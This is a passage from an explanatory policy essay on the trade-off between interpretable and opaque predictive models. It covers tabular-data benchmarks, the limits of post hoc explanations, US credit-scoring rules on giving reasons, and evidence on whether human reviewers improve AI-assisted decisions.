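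Researchers use Elo ratings, as in chess, to compare these models. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that a model with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of comparisons. On the 51 datasets of the benchmark introduced in *TabArena* (2025), Prior Labs' foundation model has a rating of 1,866. A widely used type of boosted trees, also opaque, has a rating of 1,404 after careful tuning, so the foundation model should beat it about 93% of the time. Setting up the foundation model took about 2 seconds per 1,000 rows, compared with 417 for the boosted trees. Prior Labs sells access to its models, but other developers' results agree on the ranking.

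BeyondArena, a harder benchmark with 142 datasets, includes simple models. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings for 41 methods, five of which are in the table. The last three rows show tuned versions that combine several models.

| Method | Kind of model | Elo, predicting categories | Elo, predicting quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,405 | 1,498 |
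| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,377 | 1,383 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,169 | 1,182 |
| Random forest | Many averaged trees | 962 | 924 |
| Linear | Weighted sum | 949 | 793 |

Linear models rank close to the bottom. The leading foundation model should beat them about 93% of the time when predicting categories and 98% when predicting quantities. These results count against Rudin's 2025 statement that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" on many noisy problems because they cannot. Part of Rudin's case still holds, though. Linear models predict categories about as well as random forests do, and they rank very well on some datasets and badly on others.

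Elo ratings count wins but not their margins, so a model that always wins narrowly gets a very high rating. Cheng and colleagues also report how much each method's error would fall if it were replaced by the best method for each dataset. When predicting categories, the average reduction is 31% for the linear models and 21% for CatBoost. If error means the shortfall from a perfect AUC, a 31% reduction would raise a linear model's AUC from 0.80 to about 0.86. Prior Labs warns that this measure exaggerates tiny differences on problems that every method has nearly solved.

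Average AUCs published by AIMultiple, an industry analyst, suggest a similar pattern. On small tables of numbers, logistic regression (the linear model for yes-or-no outcomes) averaged 91.2% and the best foundation model 93.7%. On small tables that mix numbers with other kinds of column, logistic regression averaged only 77.5%. Foundation models led boosted trees by about two percentage points on medium-sized and large mixed tables.

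The BeyondArena ranking includes 41 methods, but no additive models. This omission reflects what Rudin called Breiman's mistake, which was to treat linear models as the only simple ones. The gap between a good additive model and a foundation model is probably larger than the 0.017 that Selbæk and Hammer found, since foundation models now usually beat the opaque models that Selbæk and Hammer tested. Comparing the two directly, with pair terms allowed in the additive model, would give lawmakers much better evidence.

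Foundation models might be easier to explain than their size suggests. According to earlier research that Cheng and colleagues cite, models with different designs all make their final prediction by a simple comparison with similar rows. A hospital might then be able to tell a patient which past cases most influenced the result. But the network measures similarity using internal features that may mean nothing to a doctor.

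### Images, speech and language

Rudin agrees that very complex neural networks dominate for images and language. These problems usually contain little noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. The argument from noise therefore gives no reason to expect a simple model to do as well.

The inputs are also unsuitable for simple models. An additive model of a photograph would need a curve for each pixel, but a single pixel means nothing by itself. If the camera moved slightly, the same mole would fall on different pixels and nearly every term would change. The same problem would arise in a model of recorded speech if a word were spoken a moment later, and a model of text would have to account for "not" reversing the meaning of the words around it.

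Some predictions from images are noisy, such as whether a tumour will return after surgery. Simple models may still not predict as accurately as complex ones in such cases, because Rudin's argument also requires that a simple model can approximate the complex one well enough, which it usually can't with pixels as inputs. A strict legal duty to use interpretable models would therefore exclude most image, speech and language systems, whereas for tabular data it would more often just raise costs. None of the EU provisions discussed so far imposes such a duty.

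Developers can still make parts of these systems more readable. Rudin argued that some forms of interpretability can be built into image models without loss of accuracy, and suggested reasoning from cases for complex problems. For example, a skin-lesion tool might show a doctor the known melanomas that a new mole most resembles. Developers can also build expert rules into a network during training to keep its behaviour within limits people have set. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues support this approach in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), but acknowledge that most working versions are only demonstrations.

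In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to make the inner workings of language models readable. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, while forcing nearly all the connections to zero, so that each neuron depended on only a few others. The researchers could then isolate the few connections that did a simple job, such as ending a piece of quoted text in computer code with the right quotation mark. Models with fewer non-zero connections were easier to trace but less capable. Making the models larger improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero connections, far fewer than commercial language models have. For now, a rule that required a language model's inner workings to be readable would leave developers with very weak models. People disagree about whether the reasoning that models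 write out in text is an adequate substitute.

### Can explanations make up for opacity?

Rudin argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong" at least some of the time. An explanation that always matched the model would be a readable version of it, and nobody would need the opaque one. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. This matters because reliable explanations would let developers use the most accurate model and still give people reasons.

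An explanation can match a model's output and still misdescribe how the model works. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased by race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Saliency maps have a similar weakness. In one of Rudin's examples, the map of the evidence that a photograph shows a husky looks almost the same as the map of the evidence that it shows a flute.

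In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) developed this into a legal argument. They object that post hoc explanations are produced after the fact and are neither unique nor sincere. Suppose a bank tells a refused borrower that £5,000 more income would have changed the result. Two more years in the same job might have changed it as well, so the explanation is a poor guide to what the borrower should do. It also doesn't show why the model refused the loan, because the method looks for an account that fits the output, whether or not the model worked that way. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "fool's gold". They accept that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, particularly in medicine, and want lawmakers to face the choice between interpretability and accuracy openly.

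Explaining an opaque model can be harder than replacing it, for a mathematical reason. A simple model trained on patients' outcomes can compete with complex ones because noise in the outcomes keeps any model from predicting them perfectly. A finished model's predictions contain no such noise, so a simple model that approximates them loses this advantage. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that approximating an already chosen model will generally involve a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, even where predicting the real outcomes does not.

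The best evidence on the other side comes from Selbæk and Hammer, who tested whether explanations contain enough information to rebuild a model's predictions. One method they tested, SHAP, divides each prediction among the inputs, for example attributing nine points of a patient's risk to blood pressure and six to pulse. Selbæk and Hammer averaged these contributions into one curve per input, added the curves up and compared the totals with the model's predictions on new cases. The SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the predictions. LIME, which fits a simple model around each individual case, reproduced 54%. Shuffling the values within each curve made the totals worse than useless. So the explanations do contain information about the models, and good methods capture much more of it than poor ones.

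In the same experiment, predictions rebuilt from SHAP had an AUC of 0.895 on the real outcomes, almost the same as the 0.900 of an additive model trained directly on the data. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the opaque models' remaining lead to interactions between inputs, which curves for single inputs cannot show. Such curves therefore show roughly what a simple model could have done and leave out what makes the opaque model better. This limit applies to general curves. For an individual patient, the SHAP contributions always add up exactly to the prediction, but that doesn't guarantee a good explanation, since invented contributions could have the same total.

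Regulators would also have trouble checking explanations. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations to test whether established quality measures would detect the damage. One measure failed to detect shuffled curves, and measures that reward simplicity scored the damaged explanations higher than the intact ones. Garouani and colleagues add that small changes to an image, often invisible to people, can produce a misleading explanation.

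A counterfactual explanation produced by rerunning the model is at least true of that model, but Babic and Cohen object that it is only one of many possible statements. A lender with an additive model can more easily meet the Court of Justice's demand for the principles a company "actually applied", because it can show the applicant the relevant curves. A lender with an opaque model must persuade a court that its reruns or approximation are close enough, and bears the legal risk if they are not.

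## Credit scoring: what a duty to give reasons did to model choice

American lenders have had to tell applicants why they were refused since the 1970s, long before machine learning reached credit scoring. Consumer lending is therefore a test of the critics' prediction that such a duty drives companies to simple models. Complex models still entered the market, though the duty seems to have influenced how lenders build them.

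### What lenders owe a refused applicant

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop discrimination in lending, and added the duty to give reasons two years later. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal, and must either state its main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons have to be specific, so it is not enough to write that the applicant's score was too low.

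The duty is still fairly modest. According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. A lender must name the factors that affected its decision but need not explain how they did, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that three years was too short. The Court of Justice requires more of European companies, which must describe the principles they applied.

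A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires anyone who turns a person down because of information in a consumer report to notify them. This includes employers, landlords and insurers (Federal Register, 2024). A refused borrower's rights can therefore depend on how the lender obtained the data, and PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives rental history as an example.

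### From a score to reasons

A lender using a scorecard can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a reference group, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Under the commentary, the reference group can be either applicants who only just passed or all applicants, and the lender may also use other methods that give similar results. The table shows an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 200.

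| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 40 | 62 | 22 | 64 | 24 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 25 | 48 | 23 | 50 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 36 | 6 | 62 | 32 |
| Recent applications | 38 | 30 | none | 36 | none |
| Income | 34 | 26 | none | 32 | none |
| Total | 167 | 202 | | 244 | |

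If the lender gives two reasons, the first comparison yields credit use and missed payments, and the second yields length of credit history and credit use. Both answers are accurate, but they give the applicant different things to work on. So Babic and Cohen's complaint that post hoc explanations are not unique applies to a plain scorecard too.

A complex model has no column of points, but a lender can use each input's SHAP value instead. A model with hundreds of inputs may contain ten measures of late payment, each contributing too little to reach the top four even though late payment was the main problem. The lender therefore has to group related inputs before ranking them, and check that the resulting reasons match what the model does.

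### The regulator's position on complex algorithms

In 2020, staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wrote that the rules on giving reasons were flexible enough for AI models. The CFPB (2022) took a firmer line in May 2022, announcing that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons however complex their algorithms are, a reading it set out in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, the duty holds even if the model prevents the lender itself from identifying the reasons. The bureau did not forbid post hoc explanation methods, but it warned that lenders must be able to validate them, which might be impossible for some models. On that reading, the law excludes models that nobody can explain accurately and makes models that need a separate explanation method more expensive to use.

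Under a second circular, from 2023, a lender could not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one. If a bank cut someone's credit limit because of how they spent money, for instance, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, among 67 documents it withdrew that day, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page. A summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault indicates that the grounds were general, namely that even lawful guidance should return only where it was needed to reduce compliance burdens. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* adds that the bureau might reissue some of the documents.

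The duty to give reasons survived the withdrawal, because the Act and Regulation B impose it and the circulars only interpreted it. Refused applicants can still sue. The bureau has since changed Regulation B itself, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports an October 2026 lawsuit over three protections that the bureau removed or narrowed. The bureau's 2025 proposal did not change the duty to give reasons. It concerned other parts of the regulation, including liability for practices that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate. Some states are adding duties. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 2027, Colorado will make banks show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan.

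### What lenders built

FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre in Washington, found in a 2021 study that the use of machine learning was most advanced in credit cards and unsecured personal loans, particularly among online lenders and some large banks. Some of these lenders used a complex model to produce the score. Others used machine learning to find useful variables and then put them into an ordinary regression.

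Lenders also adapted complex models to make reasons easier to give. A common method is a monotonic constraint, which prevents the model from lowering its risk estimate when, for example, missed payments rise. The model can still be too complex to read, but the lender will never have to tell an applicant that too few missed payments counted against them. FinRegLab later worked with Stanford researchers to test commercial and open-source explanation tools on credit models. Some tools reliably identified the main factors behind a refusal, even in complex models, but quality varied and no tool was best for every purpose.

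Adoption since then is hard to measure because American lenders do not have to publish what kind of model they use. In its 2023 circular, the CFPB wrote only that "some creditors" used complex algorithms.

Banks had a separate reason for caution. Under SR 11-7, the model-risk guidance from 2011, their models went through independent reviews, which take longer for a complex model. The guidance also covered models that make no lending decisions, such as those that estimate trading losses. The duty to give reasons binds every lender, including online lenders outside bank supervision, yet FinRegLab's account suggests that many online lenders adopted complex models faster than banks did. Model-risk supervision therefore probably slowed banks more than the duty did. This is weak evidence, because online lenders also had newer computer systems and investors who tolerated more risk. Business loans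 might provide a better test, since lenders owe larger businesses written reasons only on request.

Some lenders may also have kept simple models because complex ones offered little gain. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compared methods on a large set of American credit files. A commercial credit score used alone had an AUC of 0.843, logistic regression with 518 variables reached 0.863, and boosted trees reached 0.868. Nearly four fifths of the boosted trees' improvement over the credit score therefore came from using more data, and the rest from the more complex model. But using more data can also create legal problems. According to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices.

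### A regulator who cannot inspect the whole model

The same three economists use credit to ask what a regulator should demand when a lender's model is too complex to inspect in full. They treat regulation as a game between a lender who wants accurate predictions and a regulator who wants something slightly different, such as smaller gaps between racial groups or more caution about a recession.

Blattner and colleagues assume that the regulator sees only a simple description of the lender's model, a linear formula in a few variables that approximates its predictions. They assume this because regulators may lack staff or legal powers, and because even the people who build complex models struggle to describe them. The regulator first sets the weights that the description must have, and the lender then chooses any model whose description has those weights. In the solution, the lender follows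 the regulator on the part of the model that the description covers and sets the rest as it prefers.

The alternative is full transparency, which here means allowing only models simple enough for the regulator to control completely. To compare the two policies, let L(x) be the prediction the lender would ideally make for an applicant with data x, and R(x) the prediction the regulator would prefer. For any function h and any small set of variables V, define

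U(h; V) = min over β of the average of (h(x) − β · xᵥ)².

This is the part of h that remains unexplained by the best linear formula in those variables. If S is the set of variables in the simple model and E the set in the explanation, then full transparency is better for the regulator when

U(R; S) < U(L − R; E).

The regulator should insist on a simple model when a simple formula can approximate the regulator's ideal better than it can approximate the disagreement between regulator and lender. Usually, this requires that the disagreement be large or hard to describe, or that the simple model lose little accuracy.

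The condition applies when the two sides want different predictions for the same person. Sometimes they differ only in which people they care about, as when a manufacturer trains a triage tool on its own sample and a hospital wants the tool to work for the hospital's patients. A simple model trades accuracy on one kind of patient for accuracy on another, and the best trade-off depends on the mix of patients. A flexible model can be accurate for every kind, so limiting complexity makes both sides worse off, provided that the manufacturer has enough data on patients like the hospital's.

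### General and targeted explanations

Most explanation tools are designed to give a general explanation, which uses the variables that best summarise the model's average behaviour. A targeted explanation instead uses the variables that best predict where the lender and the regulator disagree.

Blattner and colleagues illustrate this with two facts about a borrower, whether they have defaulted before and whether they have a credit line secured on their home. Suppose half of all applicants have a past default, half have such a credit line, and the two are independent. The lender and the regulator agree that a past default lowers the chance of repayment by 20 percentage points. The lender expects the credit line to raise it by 10 points, as it usually does. The regulator is worried about a recession, when borrowers with these credit lines do badly, and wants the line to lower the prediction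 by 10 points. The last column gives the regulator's loss, which is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and those the regulator wants.

| Policy | Effect of past default | Effect of credit line | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −20 | +10 | 100 |
| Simple model with past default only | −20 | 0 | 25 |
| Complex model, general explanation | −20 | +10 | 100 |
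| Complex model, targeted explanation | −20 | −10 | 0 |

The general explanation covers past default because it accounts for more of the variation in the lender's predictions. But the lender and the regulator already agree about past default, so requiring this explanation achieves nothing, and the regulator would do better to require the simple model. If the explanation covers the credit line instead, the complex model is the better choice.

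### The test on credit files

For their main test, Blattner and colleagues used about 300,000 files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on over 200,000 of these borrowers, using 518 variables, to predict who would repay over the next two years. They compared these with a simple linear regression that used five variables, and the explanations also covered five variables. They treated borrowers as approved if their predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The models did not use race, which the researchers inferred from names and addresses to measure gaps between groups.

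| Model | Approval gap, percentage points | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unregulated | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 0.103 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.114 |

The simple model removed most of the gap in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants. The paper's detailed results show that a gap of 1.0 point remained, although its introduction gives 1.0 point as the size of the reduction. The simple model's weakness was its larger prediction error.

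The general explanation mostly used signs of past trouble, such as the share of accounts on which the borrower had ever fallen behind. The regulator's rule cut the weight on that share from 0.256 to 0.143, so a share 10 points higher added 1.1 points less to a borrower's predicted default rate than it did under the lender's formula. The targeted explanation added variables about access to credit, such as the average limit on a person's cards, which differ more between groups.

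However, the targeted rule left a larger gap in average scores than the regulator's simple model did, at 4.0 points compared with 3.5. If the lender sets interest rates by score, minority borrowers could therefore gain equal access to loans and still pay more for them.

In a second test, the regulator cared only about outcomes in a recession, while the lender gave them a weight of 20%. Blattner and colleagues added 50,000 rejected card applicants and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in a recession. On the regulator's measure of error, the unregulated complex model, which came without an explanation, did slightly worse (0.178) than the simple model the regulator preferred (0.175). Either kind of explanation lowered the complex model's error to about 0.156.

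Blattner and colleagues conclude that lenders and regulators both prefer a complex model with a good explanation, but the lender's preference depends on which simple model is the alternative. Under the lender's own weights, its error in the recession test works out at 0.131 with the targeted explanation, 0.142 with the regulator's simple model, and 0.123 with a simple model the lender chooses itself. Such a lender would prefer a law that required a simple model but let lenders set the weights.

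### What would reverse the result

The five-variable model is a weak benchmark, since its error of 0.110 was worse than the 0.103 of a commercial credit score used alone. A linear model with all 518 variables had an error of 0.096, within 3% of the boosted trees. No applicant could follow a sum of 518 terms, but a lender could build something in between, such as an additive model with thirty well-chosen inputs. Blattner and colleagues found similar results with ten and twenty variables, though still only with linear effects. A better simple model would reduce U(R; S) and could shift the condition in favour of transparency.

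The theory also assumes that the regulator knows how the data behave and where its aims differ from the lender's, and that it can dictate exact weights. A regulator who suspects the wrong harm will choose the wrong variables, as happened with the general explanation in the credit line example. The lender in the theory only wants accurate predictions. One that wanted to avoid a group of borrowers could do so through the variables that the explanation leaves out.

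A targeted rule also needs a regulator that wants to reduce the harm. The CFPB's 2025 proposal to drop liability for unintended disparities would leave the agency little reason to look for this kind of approval gap.

If the conditions do hold, the timing of a rule affects how much it narrows design. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, note that limits on the type of model "shape the model design space" before a developer has seen any data. They see more promise in rules that apply to a finished model before anyone uses it. A regulator can run a scoring model on thousands of sample applications, but it cannot test a loan officer's future decisions that way. Such checks could be expensive, because the regulator may need the training data and staff who understand that data.

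The applicant receives none of these explanations. A rule about average card limits may close an approval gap, but a refused borrower still wouldn't learn from it which facts counted in their case. Vredenburgh's argument for a right to reasons would therefore still apply, and a lender with a complex model would still need SHAP or a similar method to write the refusal letter.

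## Does a human reviewer improve the decision?

A human reviewer can change a decision before it takes effect, whereas a person is given reasons for a decision after it is made. Whether the reviewer's changes usually improve decisions depends on how often she catches the system's errors and how often she overturns correct outputs.

Suppose a triage system ranks 1,000 patients and gets 50 wrong. A nurse reviews every ranking and corrects 20 of the 50 errors (40%). If she also overturns 3% of the 950 correct rankings, she adds 28.5 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 58.5. Her review reduces errors only if she overturns less than about 2.1% (20 / 950) of the correct rankings.

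In general, if the system is wrong in a share e of cases and the reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, review reduces errors only when her false-override rate f satisfies

f < c × e / (1 − e).

| System's error rate | Limit on f if she corrects 20% of errors | If she corrects 40% | If she corrects 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
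| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.08% |

The nurse who overturns 3% of correct rankings would clearly improve a system that is wrong in one case in five. With the same skill, she would worsen a system that is wrong in one case in a hundred. A rule that requires a person to review every output therefore becomes more likely to do harm as systems improve, unless reviewers also get better at telling which outputs are wrong.

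Errors are rarely all equally harmful, and a simple count ignores the difference. Suppose 5 of the 50 errors leave a critically ill patient waiting, and each of those does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors. The total harm without review is 45 + 500 = 545. A nurse who catches 40% of both kinds removes 18 + 200 = 218 and adds 28.5 through her own ordinary errors, so her review substantially reduces harm even though the number of errors rises. But this result could easily reverse. If just two of her own errors were grave, she would add 226.5 and do more harm than good. She would also do more harm than good if she caught only ordinary errors, because she would remove 18 and add 28.5. A hospital therefore needs to know which errors its reviewers catch and which they introduce.

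### Experiments with people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is what a human-in-the-loop rule usually means in practice.

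The results below use Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A positive number means that people working with AI did better than the alternative in that row.

| People working with AI, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
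| AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Going by these averages, a hospital without triage software would gain from a tool that advises its staff. But where the AI is already better than the staff, leaving the final decision to them produces worse results than the AI could have achieved alone. Critics of oversight rules are mostly concerned with those cases.

In two of the pooled experiments, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, but adding a person lowered accuracy in one and raised it in the other. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's answer, so they must have overturned at least 4 of the AI's 73 correct answers in every 100 cases. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors in every 100 cases. Vaccaro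 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to the AI and others to people in advance, as Buijsman's insurer does with its claims. They showed a small gain, too uncertain to rely on.

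The meta-analysis is a baseline rather than a forecast for any particular hospital. Its results vary widely between experiments, many participants were paid online workers or students, and the AI systems date from before mid-2023. Systems have improved much since then, so AI probably now outperforms people on more tasks.

### What later research adds

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and argued that the experiments had given people little chance to learn. The typical experiment had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback.

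In a version revised in August 2026, they report that when people received explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people received both, the combination tended to do better (g = +0.30), although the data are also compatible with a small loss. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

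If reviewers' improvement depends on feedback, they will improve fastest where someone can check the result independently, as a biopsy checks a diagnosis. By London's argument, these are also the uses where one can test the AI by itself.

In the three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow people case by case, they found that participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had useful signals about it. Such a reviewer improves by overriding the AI less. If she stopped overriding it altogether, she would be exactly as accurate as the AI, and paying her to review its decisions would not improve them.

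In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how it worked. The article also describes cases where oversight succeeded. British child welfare experts corrected an algorithm's erroneous advice, and operators have intervened when an autonomous car was getting into danger.

Microsoft's diagnostic study, published in *Science* in October 2026, makes it more important to know whether a human reviewer improves the decision, but does not answer that question. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that on 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI system MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without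 them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%. The cases were simulations, the physicians worked alone although specialist teams would often handle such patients, and the study did not measure patient outcomes.

Those figures compare AI with physicians and don't measure what a physician overseeing the AI would add. If a system is right 83% of the time and a physician corrects 40% of its errors, her review lowers accuracy once she overturns more than 8.2% of its correct diagnoses. Someone who finds the right diagnosis in 36% of cases might exceed that limit. She might also stay far below it, because recognising a sound diagnosis can be easier than reaching one. The meta-analysis gives some reason to expect a loss, since the AI is so much better here, but only a trial in which physicians review the AI's diagnoses could show whether review helps. Microsoft's planned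 hospital study in Boston will compare the AI's assessments with physicians' independent ones, so as described it won't measure the effect of review either.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias makes a reviewer catch fewer errors, because she accepts outputs she should have questioned. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine, makes her overturn more correct outputs. Both can occur in the same workplace, among different staff or on different kinds of case.

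Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is much older than today's AI and well documented in aviation. Psychologists often treat it as a problem of attention. A nurse who checks 100 rankings a day from a system that errs once in 1,000 will see one error every ten working days on average. To catch it, she must check the other 999 rankings just as carefully, usually while doing something else. A more reliable system makes errors harder to catch, because she has more reason to trust it and less practice at finding its faults.

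The AI Act asks providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this is enough. The bias has technical, psychological and social causes that interact, and the deployer, not the provider, controls several of them, such as workload. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because proving that automation bias caused a bad decision requires knowing what an unbiased person would have decided, and for many decisions nobody knows that. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

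The European Commission's own research centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination, one of the main harms the oversight duty is meant to address. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants, chose one from each pair to hire or lend to, and was paid according to how the chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task. Some participants had no AI. Others saw grades from either a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" AI, which used neither. These participants knew which kind of AI they had and saw how much each characteristic contributed to the grade.

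Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that bias, while the generic AI turned it into a bias against women. Neither the warning that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate nor the breakdown of its grades prevented this shift. The fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality.

Yet the participants often ignored the AI's ratings. Even when it rated one applicant clearly higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Because people often ignored the generic AI, its bias probably affected their choices less than if they had accepted its ratings automatically. But they ignored the fair AI just as often, partly to favour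 the kind of applicant they preferred.

In follow-up interviews, participants said that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted guidance on when to override the model and feedback on how their past decisions had turned out. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the work for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment was a short online task with small payments, so it can't show how recruiters behave when a career or a lawsuit is at stake. It does suggest that leaving gender out of the model can reduce gender bias more than adding a human reviewer.

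### Green's argument that oversight rules protect bad systems

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. Green argues that people mostly cannot, because they defer to algorithms when they shouldn't and often make the decision worse when they override them.

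Green's more original claim is that promising human review can lead an agency to adopt an algorithm it might otherwise have had to drop. A benefits agency can answer objections to a dubious algorithm by promising that an official will check every case, which makes the algorithm look safe. When the algorithm wrongly cuts someone's care, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who signed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The official may have had very little chance of catching the error. In an interview reported in Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025), Green said overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

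Critics of oversight rules can use only the first half of this argument. They want to let accurate systems act without a reviewer, while Green wants agencies to prove that an algorithm is fit for the decision at all and that any proposed human oversight works in practice. Agencies would then submit that case for public review before adopting the tool. Some systems that the law now permits with a reviewer would fail that process. If he is right, oversight duties have widened the market for weak advisory tools while burdening autonomous ones.

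The evidence supports Green's doubts about reviewers better than it supports a general verdict. The bird experiment shows that people who know a task well can add a lot. Testing whether promises of oversight persuade agencies to adopt tools they would otherwise reject is harder than testing a reviewer's accuracy, because it requires knowing what an agency would have done without the promise. But Green's demand for evidence is practical. A hospital could estimate a reviewer's catch rate by planting known errors, as the Spanish agency suggests, and her false-override rate by checking a sample of her overrides against patient outcomes. These two rates would be better evidence of whether oversight is effective than a description of the reviewer's training.

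### What average accuracy leaves out

Defenders of oversight reply that researchers have mostly measured average accuracy, which is a poor measure of what a human reviewer may be there to do, such as prevent a catastrophe, answer for the decision or hear an objection.

Experiments of the usual size provide almost no evidence about whether people would catch rare, disastrous mistakes. If a system makes such a mistake once in 10,000 cases, a participant who reviews 30 cases has about a 0.3% chance of seeing one. Yet the benefit of catching a few could outweigh the harm of many needless overrides, as the earlier arithmetic shows.

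A reviewer must still notice the mistake, and she is most likely to become complacent when the system almost never fails. Information that the system lacks helps her, as when data from separate warning systems exposed the false missile alarm of 1980. A nurse has such information if she can see and talk to the patient, but not if she sees only the ranking and the data behind it. For rare disasters, a second source of information and the power to stop the system may matter more than having a human sign off on every output, and a human on the loop can have both.

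Accountability is a reason to put a person in charge even if she never improves an output. A court can question a doctor and a professional body can discipline her, but this is fair only if she had the time and information to decide otherwise. The AI Act's duties on hospitals do not limit how many cases one person may oversee. Without such a limit, the law could produce the scapegoats that Elish describes. A hospital can also be held accountable as an organisation, for its choice of system and for how it monitors the results, without treating a nurse as having made each decision.

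The best argument for human review is that it lets people contest decisions, which does not require a person to check every one. Suppose a lender's system decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. Of the refused applicants, 40 appeal, including 15 who were wrongly refused. A loan officer only as accurate as the nurse, correcting 40% of errors and overturning 3% of correct outputs, would on average fix 6 of the wrong refusals and overturn 0.75 of the right ones. Reviewing the 40 appeals would therefore improve the outcome, whereas reviewing all 1,000 applications would make it worse. Errors are more common among appealed decisions because the people who appeal often know something the system got wrong.

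Human review on appeal depends on applicants having enough information to recognise a mistake, so a right to reasons makes it more useful. It doesn't correct errors in the applicant's favour, because applicants have no reason to appeal when they are wrongly granted a loan. The GDPR's right to human intervention resembles this kind of review.

### Supervising agents that work for hours

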